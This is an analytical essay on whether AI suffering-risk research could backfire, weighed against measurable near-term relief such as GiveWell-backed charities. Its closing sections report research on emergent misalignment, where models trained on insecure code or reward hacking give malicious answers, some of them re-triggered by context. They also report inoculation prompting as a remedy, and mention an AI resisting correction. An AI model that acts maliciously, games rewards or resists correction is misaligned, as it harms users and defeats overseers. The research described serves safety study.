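# Feedback Loops and Worldview Diversification as Hedges Against Suffering-Risk Work That Backfires

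## What choice does a person who wants to reduce suffering face?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering far exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far. A small number of researchers study how such suffering could come about and how to make it less likely, and much of their work concerns advanced AI. Other people who care just as much about suffering put their money and time into near-term relief, which reduces the suffering of humans or animals alive now or soon and has at least some measurable effects. Examples include malaria nets, pain relief for the dying and campaigns against battery cages. Deciding how to divide resources between the research and the relief would be hard in any case, but it is harder because the research may backfire by increasing the suffering it is meant to reduce, possibly without anyone noticing.

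In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni sorts suffering risks by cause. Some would be incidental, a side effect of pursuing some large goal, much as factory farming is a side effect of the demand for cheap meat. Some would be deliberate, caused by a vengeful or sadistic agent with great power, human or artificial. Others would be natural, as wild animals might suffer on a huge scale with nobody stepping in to help. The number of victims could be enormous if civilisation spreads through space or creates digital minds able to suffer, though philosophers dispute whether such minds are possible. DiGiovanni cites the growth of meat production as a precedent, from at least 10 billion land animals killed a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are, but the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in *'S-risks'* that futures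 worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

People commonly use expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, to compare a small chance of preventing something enormous with a good chance of preventing something modest. Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects, with invented numbers for each. A research project has a 3% chance of preventing 1,000 units of suffering, a 2% chance of backfiring and adding 1,000 units, and a 95% chance of changing nothing. Its expected value is (0.03 × 1,000) − (0.02 × 1,000) = 10 units prevented. A relief project has a 90% chance of preventing 5 units and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 4.5 units, less than half that of the research. But if the research's chance of backfiring is 2.6% instead of 2%, its expected value falls to 4 units, below that of the relief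 project. At 4%, it is −10, meaning the grant does harm on average.

Nobody can measure a difference of one or two percentage points in the chance of a unique event decades away. This causes sign uncertainty, not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. A donor who trusted the 3% and the 2% would still face some sign uncertainty, as anyone who takes a gamble does, but could act on the average effect. If the donor can't tell 2% from 4%, even the average might be negative.

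### The people and the money

80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on suffering risks. The larger of the two organisations it lists is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that concentrates on AI. The charity's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) shows an average of 17 staff that year and spending of £2.36 million. About £600,000 of this went on rent and maintenance, and the charity was leaving an expensive office, so the total overstates what the research cost. Its income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. By November 2026 the charity's *Team* page listed nine staff, six of them researchers, and four research affiliates who work more independently.

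The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked donors for $400,000 for 2026. The money would pay for one to three researchers to run experiments on language models, one researcher to work on "strategic readiness", a community coordinator, and computing power, with enough left over to maintain twelve months of reserves. The experiments are about "personas", the character-like patterns of behaviour that a model can fall into, and in particular how training produces malicious ones. A more theoretical line of work concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that should leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, so that a failed negotiation does less damage. The charity's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that a shortage of people was holding back this theoretical work. A few hundred thousand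 dollars can therefore decide whether a line of research has one person on it or two.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists the charity's funders as individual donors and a handful of institutions: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 across AI conflict, misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems, according to its EA Forum entry.

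The other organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), is smaller still. It has historically run on about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. It then had seven people, equivalent to about five full-time posts, and one of its founders took no regular salary. It studies both suffering risks and ethics that give priority to suffering, and all of its money comes from individuals, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

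Near-term relief operates on a much larger scale. GiveWell, which finds cost-effective global health programmes and steers donations to them, directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, well over a hundred times the Center on Long-Term Risk's annual spending. It estimates that the programmes will save 86,000 lives, and it expects its grantmaking for 2026 to approach or pass $1 billion. Animal charities are smaller. The Humane League, which presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, described a $3.6 million shortfall as 16% of its 2025 operating budget, which implies a budget of about $22.5 million. It estimates that its campaigns spare a hen from a cage for about $0.50, so $400,000 would spare some 800,000 hens. It warns that costs may rise as the easier companies run out. Still, its estimate could be checked against barns and invoices, while nobody can produce a comparable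 figure for a researcher on strategic readiness.

### The argument for moving resources

The case for shifting money from the research to the relief has four steps:

1. Research on how AI could cause vast suffering can do harm.
2. If it does, nobody will observe the harm in time to correct it.
3. Near-term relief has observed results, and people can correct it when the results disappoint.
4. So resources should move from the research to near-term relief.

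People in the field acknowledge that their work could do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine those improvements. Teo Ajantaival's *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025) urges readers to avoid premature action because increasing s-risks "could be the worst thing we ever do".

The claim about observation is also hard to dispute, at least for the outcome that matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk surveys and interviews participants in its programmes, submits articles to journals and conferences, and asks outside researchers to comment on drafts. A good referee will catch a faulty proof but cannot tell whether publishing the proof made a conflict between AI systems, decades later, more or less likely. Ajantaival points out that preventive work may leave nothing to show even when people do it right. A lack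 of visible results is therefore to be expected whether the research helps, harms or does nothing.

Work to relieve present suffering has a fuller record of results. Companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free commitments that fell due by the end of 2024, according to The Humane League's *Humane League Annual Report 2025*, and campaigners can pressure the companies that missed the other 8%.

The argument is weakest at the word "so". Everything before it concerns whether people can see and fix their mistakes, not how much suffering is at stake. In the invented example above, the donor could accept that the research might backfire without anyone ever knowing, and that the relief project was easy to monitor, and still prefer an expected 10 units to 4.5. The argument needs another premise, perhaps that a large estimate should count for less when nobody can check it, or that the chance of harm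 is close enough to the chance of good for the two to cancel out. Either premise might be true, but neither follows from the fact that relief is measurable.

This disagreement can be about values, between people who care about the present and people who care about the future, but it doesn't have to be. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering in humans, in other animals and possibly in artificial minds, and a donor to the hen campaigns could share that aim. DiGiovanni separates two parts of longtermism, the view that people should focus on influencing the long-term future. The moral part is that most of the beings whom present actions could affect will live later, and they count. The factual part is that people alive now can predictably do those beings some good. The four-step argument does not depend on rejecting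 the moral part. Two donors could agree that pain matters equally whoever feels it and whenever it happens, and still fund different work because one of them doubts that anybody can tell helpful research from harmful research.

### Baumann's version of the objection

This doubt is an old one within the field. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2020) wrote that the main argument against a long-term focus is that long-term outcomes are hard to improve predictably. He attributed this difficulty to great uncertainty about the future and a lack of reliable feedback loops, in which people observe results, compare them with what they expected and change what they do next. Baumann himself works in the field, at the Center for Reducing Suffering, and is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

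He gave three reasons for the difficulty. First, later decisions can undo most of what people achieve now, unless something locks it in. Second, future decision-makers may be much better placed to solve many problems, in which case people today have a comparative advantage in short-term work. Third, in a long or large future, a vast number of other people will also shape the outcome, so any one person's influence shrinks as the stakes grow. On some accounts, this loss of influence exactly cancels the astronomical stakes, unless the present is an exceptional time.

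Baumann replied that none of this makes the attempt entirely futile. People who see no good opportunity now can save and invest, then spend the money when better ones appear. They can also try to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that this carries over into the very long term. He found the case for prioritising suffering risks moderately convincing and thought further work on them valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". He also wanted researchers to find proxies, measurable things that stand in for the outcome they care about, because reasoning about suffering risks is so abstract.

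These replies address the risk of futility better than the risk of backfire. Baumann's three reasons all explain why an effort today might achieve little, and a patient investor avoids wasting money on such an effort. But aiming a century ahead does not solve the problem of efforts that make things worse, since a donor will not live to see those results either. Saving does avoid acting on a mistaken theory now, but it helps only if whoever spends the money later can judge better.

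DiGiovanni has another reply, which bears more directly on AI. Some technologies might push the world into a persistent state, meaning one that lasts for a very long time. If AI could do this soon, a researcher would not need to forecast centuries of history, only to know which state is worse and what makes it more likely in the near term. DiGiovanni concedes that identifying the dangerous states might still be very hard. The reply also gives a reason against saving, because the world may enter a persistent state while an investor waits for better opportunities.

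### What a donor might conclude

The boldest response for a donor who finds the four steps at least partly persuasive is to move everything to relief. Worry about backfire isn't enough to justify this. The donor must either think that the research is worth less than relief on average, after counting the possible harm, or refuse on principle to act on estimates that nobody can test. Money is also easier to move than people. Baumann suggests that relatively few people have the skills and temperament for abstract research on the far future, and a theorist who is good at it may not add much to a malaria programme.

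A donor could instead fund both relief and suffering-risk research. One rationale is worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several plausible sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Baumann's moderate verdict is compatible with funding both, though he does not work out a split. Some projects may reduce both present suffering and distant risks by promoting what Ajantaival calls "common-ground proxies", such as wider moral concern and stronger habits of cooperation. The choice also depends on whether the donor wants to balance their own giving or the world's. The world already spends far more on relief than on suffering-risk research, so a donor who cares about the overall mixture could give everything to the research and barely change the balance.

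The donor could also delay, either by investing the money, as Baumann suggests, or by funding research now and asking researchers not to intervene until the case looks robust, meaning likely to survive more information and reflection. 80,000 Hours gives advice similar to the second option, which is to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantive in it. The strategic-readiness post in the $400,000 appeal has the same purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants whoever holds the post to analyse how the charity's own projects could backfire and which real-world developments would show that it was time to act. So a donor who favours the second kind of delay has a reason to answer the appeal. That kind of delay protects against rash interventions, but less well against research that does harm simply by existing.

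Finally, a donor could change nothing. They may have already accounted for backfire and still favor the research, or they may think the people closest to the work are best placed to look for its dangers. But much of the charity's research on when to intervene is not public, so a donor who reasons this way is largely trusting the same small group to do the work and to notice if it is going wrong.

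## How does feedback correct mistakes?

The argument for moving money to near-term relief depends on people being able to correct relief work when the results disappoint, which takes more than seeing the results. Suppose a nurse is adjusting the dose of a painkiller for a dying patient. Within the hour, the patient can tell the nurse how much it hurts, while there is still time to change the dose. If the pain had been steady all day and eases soon after the injection, the drug is probably the cause. The nurse will use what they learn when treating other patients, but they also have to be willing to stop giving a drug that doesn't work.

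Feedback corrects mistakes less well if any of these conditions is missing. Results that arrive after a charity has spent its money can only help with later spending. When nobody can trace a result to an action, people can take credit for lucky successes and blame their failures on bad luck. If nobody will repeat an action, there is no later attempt to improve. And an organisation that relies on a programme for its income may keep running it whatever the results.

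### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have studied similar conditions in individuals. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were often excellent, expected to disagree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that experience produces skill only where the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people get long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The political experts whom Philip Tetlock studied, by contrast, made long-term forecasts no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call it a consensus that expertise emerges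 only under specifiable conditions.

Skill in one part of a job may not carry over to another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial or intelligence analyst can get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and hardly any on long-term ones, yet feel equally sure of both. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has learned anything.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. His observations were accurate, prompt and frequent, and they strengthened his trust in a practice that was making people ill.

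Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which a charity needs less if it can run a trial. They also report that simple statistical rules often outperform experts when the cues are weak, provided there are many similar cases and an outcome to measure. People can therefore learn in a noisy field, but someone trying to influence a unique event decades away has neither similar cases nor an outcome to measure.

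### Three simulations

In July 2026 the software engineer Dan Pandori posted *The Learning Trap*, an essay that uses simulations to examine the value of feedback to an agent that cannot rank its options. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code. Pandori chose the argument from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and endorsed them. The essay challenges Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that people understand long-run consequences too coarsely for impartial altruism to favour any option over another.

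The first simulation has ten interventions and a safe option worth exactly zero. Each intervention has a fixed true value per step, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half do harm. An agent makes 500 choices, and whenever it tries an intervention it receives a noisy reading of that intervention's value. The essay compares three main agents over 300 runs:

- The precise Bayesian starts with a single probability distribution for each intervention and updates it after each reading. At each step it draws a plausible value for every intervention from its current beliefs, then acts on the highest if that is above zero.
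- The free-picker has imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of one. Its average guess for an untried intervention ranges from −1.5 to +1.5. It rules out an option only if the option's best case is worse than some rival's worst case, and it picks at random among the rest.
- The defaulter has the same imprecise credences but takes the safe option unless an intervention's worst case is above zero.

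The precise Bayesian accumulated an average value of about 661 and the free-picker about 670, a difference small enough to reverse when the random numbers changed. An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would have averaged about 770. The defaulter accumulated zero because it never acted in the 300 runs. Every intervention began with a worst case below zero, and the agent could not narrow the range without trying one. The free-picker began with eleven options it could not rank and had fewer than two left, on average, after 100 steps.

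Being unable to rank the options therefore lost almost none of the possible value in this simulation, while treating that inability as a reason for caution lost all of it. But mistakes are very easy to correct in this setting, because each reading covers the intervention's whole value and arrives immediately, and a bad choice affects only one step out of 500. Someone comparing painkillers may be in roughly this position.

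The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions, one that does good and one that does an equal amount of harm. It acts on its best guess about which is which and never sees the outcome. Over 200,000 draws, best guesses earned an average of 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002. Coin flips earned the same, and doing nothing earned zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions like this.

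The result follows from the set-up, because the code makes the guess independent of the truth. If the guess had a correlation of 0.1 with the truth, acting on it would gain about 0.08 standard deviations of an action's value per decision, on average. So a best guess can still be useful without feedback, because theory or analogy might connect it to the truth. But without feedback the agent can't check whether the correlation is slightly positive, zero or negative, and if it is negative, the agent would do better to flip a coin.

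The third simulation is really a piece of algebra about whether to explore. An agent can stay in a familiar domain that pays 1 per step for T steps, for a total of T. Or it can enter an unfamiliar domain, which is favourable with probability p and pays g per step, for a total of gT. If the domain turns out to be harmful, the agent pays a one-off cost c, earns nothing for that step and goes home for the remaining T − 1 steps. Exploring is better on average when

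p × gT + (1 − p) × (T − 1 − c) > T.

Subtracting T from both sides and rearranging gives p(g − 1)T > (1 − p)(1 + c). The two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = (1 + c) / ((g − 1)T + 1 + c).

With g = 2 and c = 50, the threshold is 51/(T + 51), which is 0.84 when T is 10, 0.34 when T is 100 and 0.09 when T is 500. A longer horizon favours exploring because the harm happens once, whereas the benefit continues for as long as the agent does. Even an agent that can only place p somewhere between 0.15 and 0.9 should explore when T is 500, since the whole range lies above the threshold. The same is true for any horizon longer than 289 steps.

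The model assumes that the harm is limited, that the agent sees it on first contact, and that the agent can then retreat. If the agent can't detect the harm or can't leave, it loses h at every step, for a total of −hT in the harmful case. A longer horizon then multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, so T cancels out of the comparison. The threshold becomes (1 + h)/(g + h), which is two-thirds when g = 2 and h = 1. People who worry that suffering-risk research could backfire have this sort of harm in mind, one that nobody notices and perhaps nobody can undo.

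*The Learning Trap* considers the possibility of unlimited harm. It argues that inaction could have unlimited bad consequences too, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer inaction. That is fair, but it also gives no reason to explore.

### DiGiovanni's reply

DiGiovanni replied under the essay four days later that he had never recommended inaction. He claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option, including doing nothing, but that people can still choose for other reasons. So the defaulter, the agent that did badly in the first simulation, does not represent his view. Pandori accepted this but maintained that acting is the better choice because of the evidence it produces.

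DiGiovanni's second objection is that exploring reveals less in reality than in the third simulation, where the agent learns everything that matters about the unfamiliar domain in one visit. People who engage with a real problem do learn of new considerations, but they would need to learn of every one that could turn an action's expected value from good to bad. A researcher might discover five such considerations, each reversing the conclusion, and still have no idea whether there is a sixth.

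He also pointed out that nobody knows T. He granted, for the sake of argument, that exploring wins for some length of time, but if beliefs about T are imprecise enough, the comparison is indeterminate again. With the essay's own numbers, if p could be as low as 0.15 and T could be anywhere from 100 to 500, exploring is better for some values of p and T and worse for others.

Pandori replied that the disagreement is mostly empirical. He expects that people who make short- and medium-term predictions and see how they turn out will become better calibrated about the long term too. The work on fractionated expertise counts against this, since analysts with ample short-term feedback can remain overconfident about the long term. But it doesn't settle the question, because calibration might transfer better for people who track their accuracy than for those who rely on impressions. Pandori also asked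 what DiGiovanni could observe that would change his mind.

### No Lean Season

People doing relief work have sometimes found a mistake and acted on it. No Lean Season made small interest-free loans to poor farm workers in northern Bangladesh so they could travel to find jobs in the months when work and food run short. In the first trial, in 2008, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*, and members of those households ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. A 2014 trial was also encouraging, but a 2013 trial did not increase migration, possibly because of political violence that year.

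GiveWell named the programme a top charity in November 2017, estimating that it was about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Good Ventures, a foundation, gave it $11.5 million because of that status. Evidence Action, the charity that ran the programme with a local partner, offered loans to 158,155 households that year, up from 16,268 the year before. It also worked with university researchers to test the expanded version.

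*No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that could detect effects on neighbours as well as on borrowers. The researchers randomly chose which branches, or groups of villages, would have the programme. Within those branches, they offered loans in a tight cluster of villages but left out one village in the middle and others further away. They could then compare both the villages offered loans and those left out with villages in branches that had no programme.

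Migration in the villages with loans was 0.9 percentage points higher than in branches without the programme, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The true effect could plausibly have been between −6 and +8 points, but not the 22 points found in 2008. Household income was slightly lower, but the difference could easily be chance. In the villages left out of the programme in the middle of the clusters, migration was about 7 points lower, which a survey of borrowers alone could not have detected. This is weak evidence that the programme harmed people it did not serve.

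GiveWell had expected No Lean Season to achieve 80% of the migration effect seen in the most promising earlier trial. It cut this to 40%, which halved its cost-effectiveness estimate, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. About a year after the disappointing season began, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed that the programme should lose its top-charity status, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for it.

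The trial did not show why the programme had failed. Loan officers with targets to meet may have lent to people who would have migrated anyway. There had also been severe floods, and some workers may have gained at the expense of others. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) later estimated the effect of a loan offer at 12 percentage points at scale, compared with 25 to 40 in the pilots. In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, they argued that handing decisions to field staff can cause such a drop. If that is right, the sensible response would be to supervise staff better, but if the loans don't work in large numbers, it would be to close the programme.

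Evidence Action planned to continue, and ran another large trial in 2018. It closed the programme in 2019 after hearing allegations of forged government approval and a request for a bribe. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, the charity broke with its local partner and decided that finding a new one would cost too much given the 2017 results. Those results had led it to stop fundraising, but were only part of its reason for closing the programme.

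One event from that period shows how hard it can be to trace harm. In January 2019 a truck hit a shed at a brick kiln and killed 13 people sleeping inside, five of them from households that had received the programme's money. Four of the five were teenagers, too young for the programme, and GiveWell thought they might have travelled independently of it. GiveWell saw no good reason to believe the programme made such accidents more likely. A trial would need to be very large to detect a small increase in deaths that rare.

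### Monitoring that confirmed a mistake

GiveWell recently began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it later believes happened. The largest correction so far concerns a January 2022 grant of about $65 million for Evidence Action to install and maintain chlorine dispensers beside rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to add chlorine to their container before filling it with water.

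By the end of 2023, Evidence Action had about 53,000 dispensers in place, slightly more than planned. Its staff found chlorine in the water of 56% of the households they tested, close to the 55% GiveWell had projected. But a separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell had partly funded for other reasons, covered some of the same villages and found far less chlorine there.

Evidence Action then ran a better comparison in 69 Kenyan villages, where its staff repeated their usual monitoring while independent workers tried to survey every household. The full survey implied that about 40% fewer people were using the dispensers than the charity had believed. GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, still described implementation as having gone well, but lowered the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from seven times that of cash to five. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when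 it's hard* reports that independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi then found about 70% fewer people with detectable chlorine in their water than the monitoring had indicated.

The monitoring had several faults that all biased the results in the same direction. The volunteers who promoted the dispensers also listed the households for staff to sample, and they tended to list known users. The staff who tested the water worked alongside the people running the programme, and they read the results by matching a colour against a wheel, which leaves room for judgement. Supervisors phoned 5–10% of the households to check the work, but these calls tested whether staff had followed procedure and could not reveal a biased sample. Collecting more data in the same way would have increased confidence in the wrong figure without correcting it.

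GiveWell decided not to renew its support in Malawi and Uganda, and said in its *Podcast Episode 25* (2026) that it should have paid for independent checks sooner. Evidence Action is leaving Malawi over 24 months and keeping 55% of its Ugandan operation. The revised cost of preventing the loss of one year of healthy life in Malawi was $1,061, above Evidence Action's limit of $690. The correction came about four years after the grant and depended partly on an unrelated study that happened to be in the right villages.

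Other lookbacks have produced large revisions in both directions. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) estimates that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums for having their children vaccinated, prevented 7,900 deaths instead of the expected 4,300. It also estimates that a vitamin A grant to Helen Keller Intl, also in Nigeria, was on track to prevent 450 deaths instead of the expected 2,200. Twelve days after publishing these reviews, GiveWell found and corrected a mistake in its calculations.

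All of these corrections changed the estimated size of a benefit. GiveWell still believes that each programme helped, so none is an example of discovering that relief had backfired. The evidence for the benefit is also more direct in some cases than in others. For malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers compared children born at different times relative to the local campaigns and estimated that the risk of death fell by about 25%, according to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*. For New Incentives, GiveWell's Alex Cohen explained that there was no new trial to show whether deaths had fallen. Staff instead combined better figures for costs and enrolment with older research on the effects of vaccination.

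### Deworming

Even dozens of trials may not end an argument about whether a programme works. Charities help governments give deworming pills to whole schools in places where intestinal worms are common, for less than $0.50 per treatment according to Evidence Action's *A Change in Designation, Not Evaluation*. *Public health deworming programmes for soil-transmitted helminths in children* (Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 trials with 84,336 participants, plus one trial of a million children, and found no apparent improvement in height, haemoglobin or cognition. Studies in two places more than twenty years earlier had shown large weight gains, but newer and larger studies had not found them. Paul Garner, one of the reviewers, said in Science Codex's *Deworming programmes for soil-transmitted helminths* that donors and countries should reassess mass treatment.

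GiveWell has instead relied mainly on a single Kenyan trial whose researchers followed the children for about twenty years and looked at their incomes as adults. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different outcomes, and both could be right about the evidence they emphasise. Repeating the Kenyan trial would take another twenty years. More recent work has not settled the short-run effects either, since a 2024 meta-analysis did find gains in weight and growth where infection is common, according to Every Drop's *Deworm the World*.

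Analysts can also reach different answers from the same data. SoGive's *Economic losers*, based on about 200 hours of research, estimates that deworming is 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash, while GiveWell had estimated 12 to 19 times. SoGive's figure is lower mainly because dewormed children may grow up to get jobs that other people would have had. A comparison of treated and untreated workers cannot separate new income from income that other people would otherwise have earned.

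GiveWell has since removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities, as Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports. But in March 2024 it recommended a further $4.4 million for deworming in four countries, though it was very uncertain how many years of mass treatment are worthwhile, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World*. When it reviewed an older grant in India, it found large discrepancies between the government's data and Evidence Action's. The programme's impact was hard to establish because nobody had funded a survey of coverage before the work began, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026).

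The case for deworming thus partly resembles the case for research on distant risks, because a cheap intervention might bring a large benefit only decades later. With deworming, however, researchers could find the Kenyan children as adults and ask what they earned.

### Track records of methods, organisations and classes

A donor who says that relief has a good track record might mean a method, an organisation or near-term relief as a whole, and evidence about one may be poor evidence about another.

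A method's track record comes from everyone who has tried it, and the results may not hold when someone else uses it. In Kenya, a charity raised pupils' test scores by hiring teachers on fixed-term contracts. According to The Economist's *More is less*, the government then adopted the idea nationally, promised the new teachers union representation after a political backlash, and saw no effect. A programme can also fail even though its method works. Chlorine still makes water safer, but the programme in Malawi failed because too few people were using it.

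An organisation can be open about bad results and still collect inaccurate data, as Evidence Action's record shows. It ran the migration loans, the chlorine dispensers and much of the deworming, so its history could be called a series of disappointments. GiveWell, however, saw the 2017 trial as a sign of unusual honesty and said that the charity's openness had increased its confidence. But the dispenser monitoring was already unreliable when GiveWell relied on it in 2022.

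The evidence that near-term relief as a whole corrects its mistakes is much weaker than these cases might suggest. GiveWell wrote in 2018 that very few of the hundreds of organisations it had dealt with had tested a programme as rigorously as Evidence Action had. A relief charity chosen at random does work that people could measure, but probably nobody has measured it well or would stop it if the results were bad. The Humane League's figure of 92% of cage-free commitments fulfilled is good evidence about campaigns of that kind, weaker evidence about the same charity's next campaign on another issue, and no evidence about hospice care.

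## How could AI suffering-risk research backfire, and would anyone notice?

Researchers who want to stop AI from causing vast suffering can't observe the eventual results of their work, so they have to anticipate how it might backfire. The routes they have described tend to begin with apparent success, such as a better-behaved AI system or a widely read paper, which means that good early results don't rule out later harm.

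### Values that are almost right

Most goals an AI could have are unrelated to suffering. An AI pursuing one of these might cause suffering as a by-product, but it would have no reason to seek it out. If researchers give a powerful AI goals that refer to conscious minds and how they feel, it may deliberately create suffering on a huge scale if a programming error reverses such a goal or if the AI works from a mistaken account of happiness. DiGiovanni calls this a near miss and gives a low-stakes example. OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible. The researchers could read the text and fix the bug, but people may not get that chance with an AI powerful enough to resist correction.

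Whether research makes this danger worse depends on what AI would be like without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with unrelated values causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100, and an AI with the intended values causes none. Safety work cuts the chance of unrelated values from 70% to 50% and raises the chance of the intended ones from 20% to 38%, but the chance of a near miss also rises, from 10% to 12%. Expected suffering then increases from 10.7 units to 12.5. If instead unrelated values were never likely, and the work turns some near misses into successes, cutting the chance of a near miss from 40% to 30%, expected suffering falls from 40 units to 30.

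People disagree about whether AI safety work is more likely to raise or lower the risk of suffering. MichaelStJules (2021) asked about this on an online forum in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. A safety researcher posting as steve2152 compared the problem to darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, some other parts of the board are disasters, and a dart that misses the board scores zero, because an AI with unrelated goals would probably have no use for conscious minds. Better aim would be dangerous if most darts missed the board. But steve2152 expected developers to hit the board anyway, because they all want AI to follow their intentions and the obvious techniques would get them roughly there. In that case, better aim should mostly help.

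MichaelStJules was not convinced that work on alignment, meaning getting AI to act as its designers intend, reduces suffering risks. An AI closer to human values may be more inclined to create new minds, some of them miserable, and rival AIs could exploit its concern for suffering by threatening to cause it. DiGiovanni also doubts that alignment work is robustly good for reducing these risks. Campaigns to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings could backfire in a similar way, because people who value such beings' lives may bring more of them into existence.

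### Survival, publicity and promotion

Safety work that makes an AI less likely to kill everyone may also preserve futures in which suffering can occur. The surviving civilisation could spread through space, and some of its members or machines could create suffering that an empty world would not have contained. MichaelStJules points out that research aimed specifically at suffering risks can have this effect too. But human extinction might not leave the world empty. An AI that took over could run huge numbers of suffering minds to help it make plans, or fight other AIs. People who survived might also reflect on their values and decide to prevent suffering, including any that exists elsewhere in the universe. Survival could therefore increase or reduce suffering, depending largely on how the survivors would treat beings with no power.

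Publicity is risky because a warning may reach people who want to do harm. A detailed account of how an AI could inflict suffering might give ideas to a sadistic ruler, or to someone who wants to make a frightening threat. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who would enjoy causing suffering may be unusually good at gaining power. Even without malicious readers, advocating an ethics centred on suffering might provoke opponents into promoting the reverse, or lead well-meaning people to take drastic steps based on poor predictions.

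Experimenters face a version of the publicity problem when they show how to make a model malicious. Someone who wants a malicious model can already train one on openly malicious material, so a paper on subtler methods may add little, though it could still help someone who needs training data that looks innocent.

Promoting a remedy can also undermine it, a risk the Center on Long-Term Risk recognises with its own bargaining reform, safe Pareto improvements. Suppose a campaign persuades one company to adopt a crude version early, and the campaigners count this as a victory. The company's rivals suspect a trick and later refuse a better version.

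### What the experiments can show

Feedback on this research could come at three levels: other researchers replicate an experiment, developers adopt a technique, and suffering decreases. The Center's experiments on emergent misalignment have had plenty of feedback from other researchers. In these experiments, researchers further train a finished language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security flaws. The model then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions, for instance by promoting anti-human views.

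The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the paper that first described the effect. It then contributed to a paper showing that examples of reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task) can also cause the effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have published follow-up work.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center, tested a remedy in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In a harmless first demonstration, they trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they removed the instruction and asked new questions, the model almost never answered in Spanish but often still used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

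They then tried the same thing with malice, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The three training sets covered insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The third set contained nothing harmful but still produced some emergent misalignment. The team asked each trained model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 50. With three training runs per condition, each result was based on up to 2,400 answers.

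The instruction substantially lowered the rate of misaligned answers for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. In the insecure-code experiment, a similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaws did not help, which suggests that the instruction's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues found the same protective effect in a smaller OpenAI model and in an open model from another developer. They also describe another group's finding that inoculation let small open models learn new abilities without becoming misaligned. A third group reported success with a similar technique in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, whereas Tan and colleagues had only tested training on worked examples.

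However, inoculated models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally, and some instructions brought the bad behaviour out again. Even "You write secure code" could do this in a model trained on insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to show this behaviour only when something in the context triggers it.

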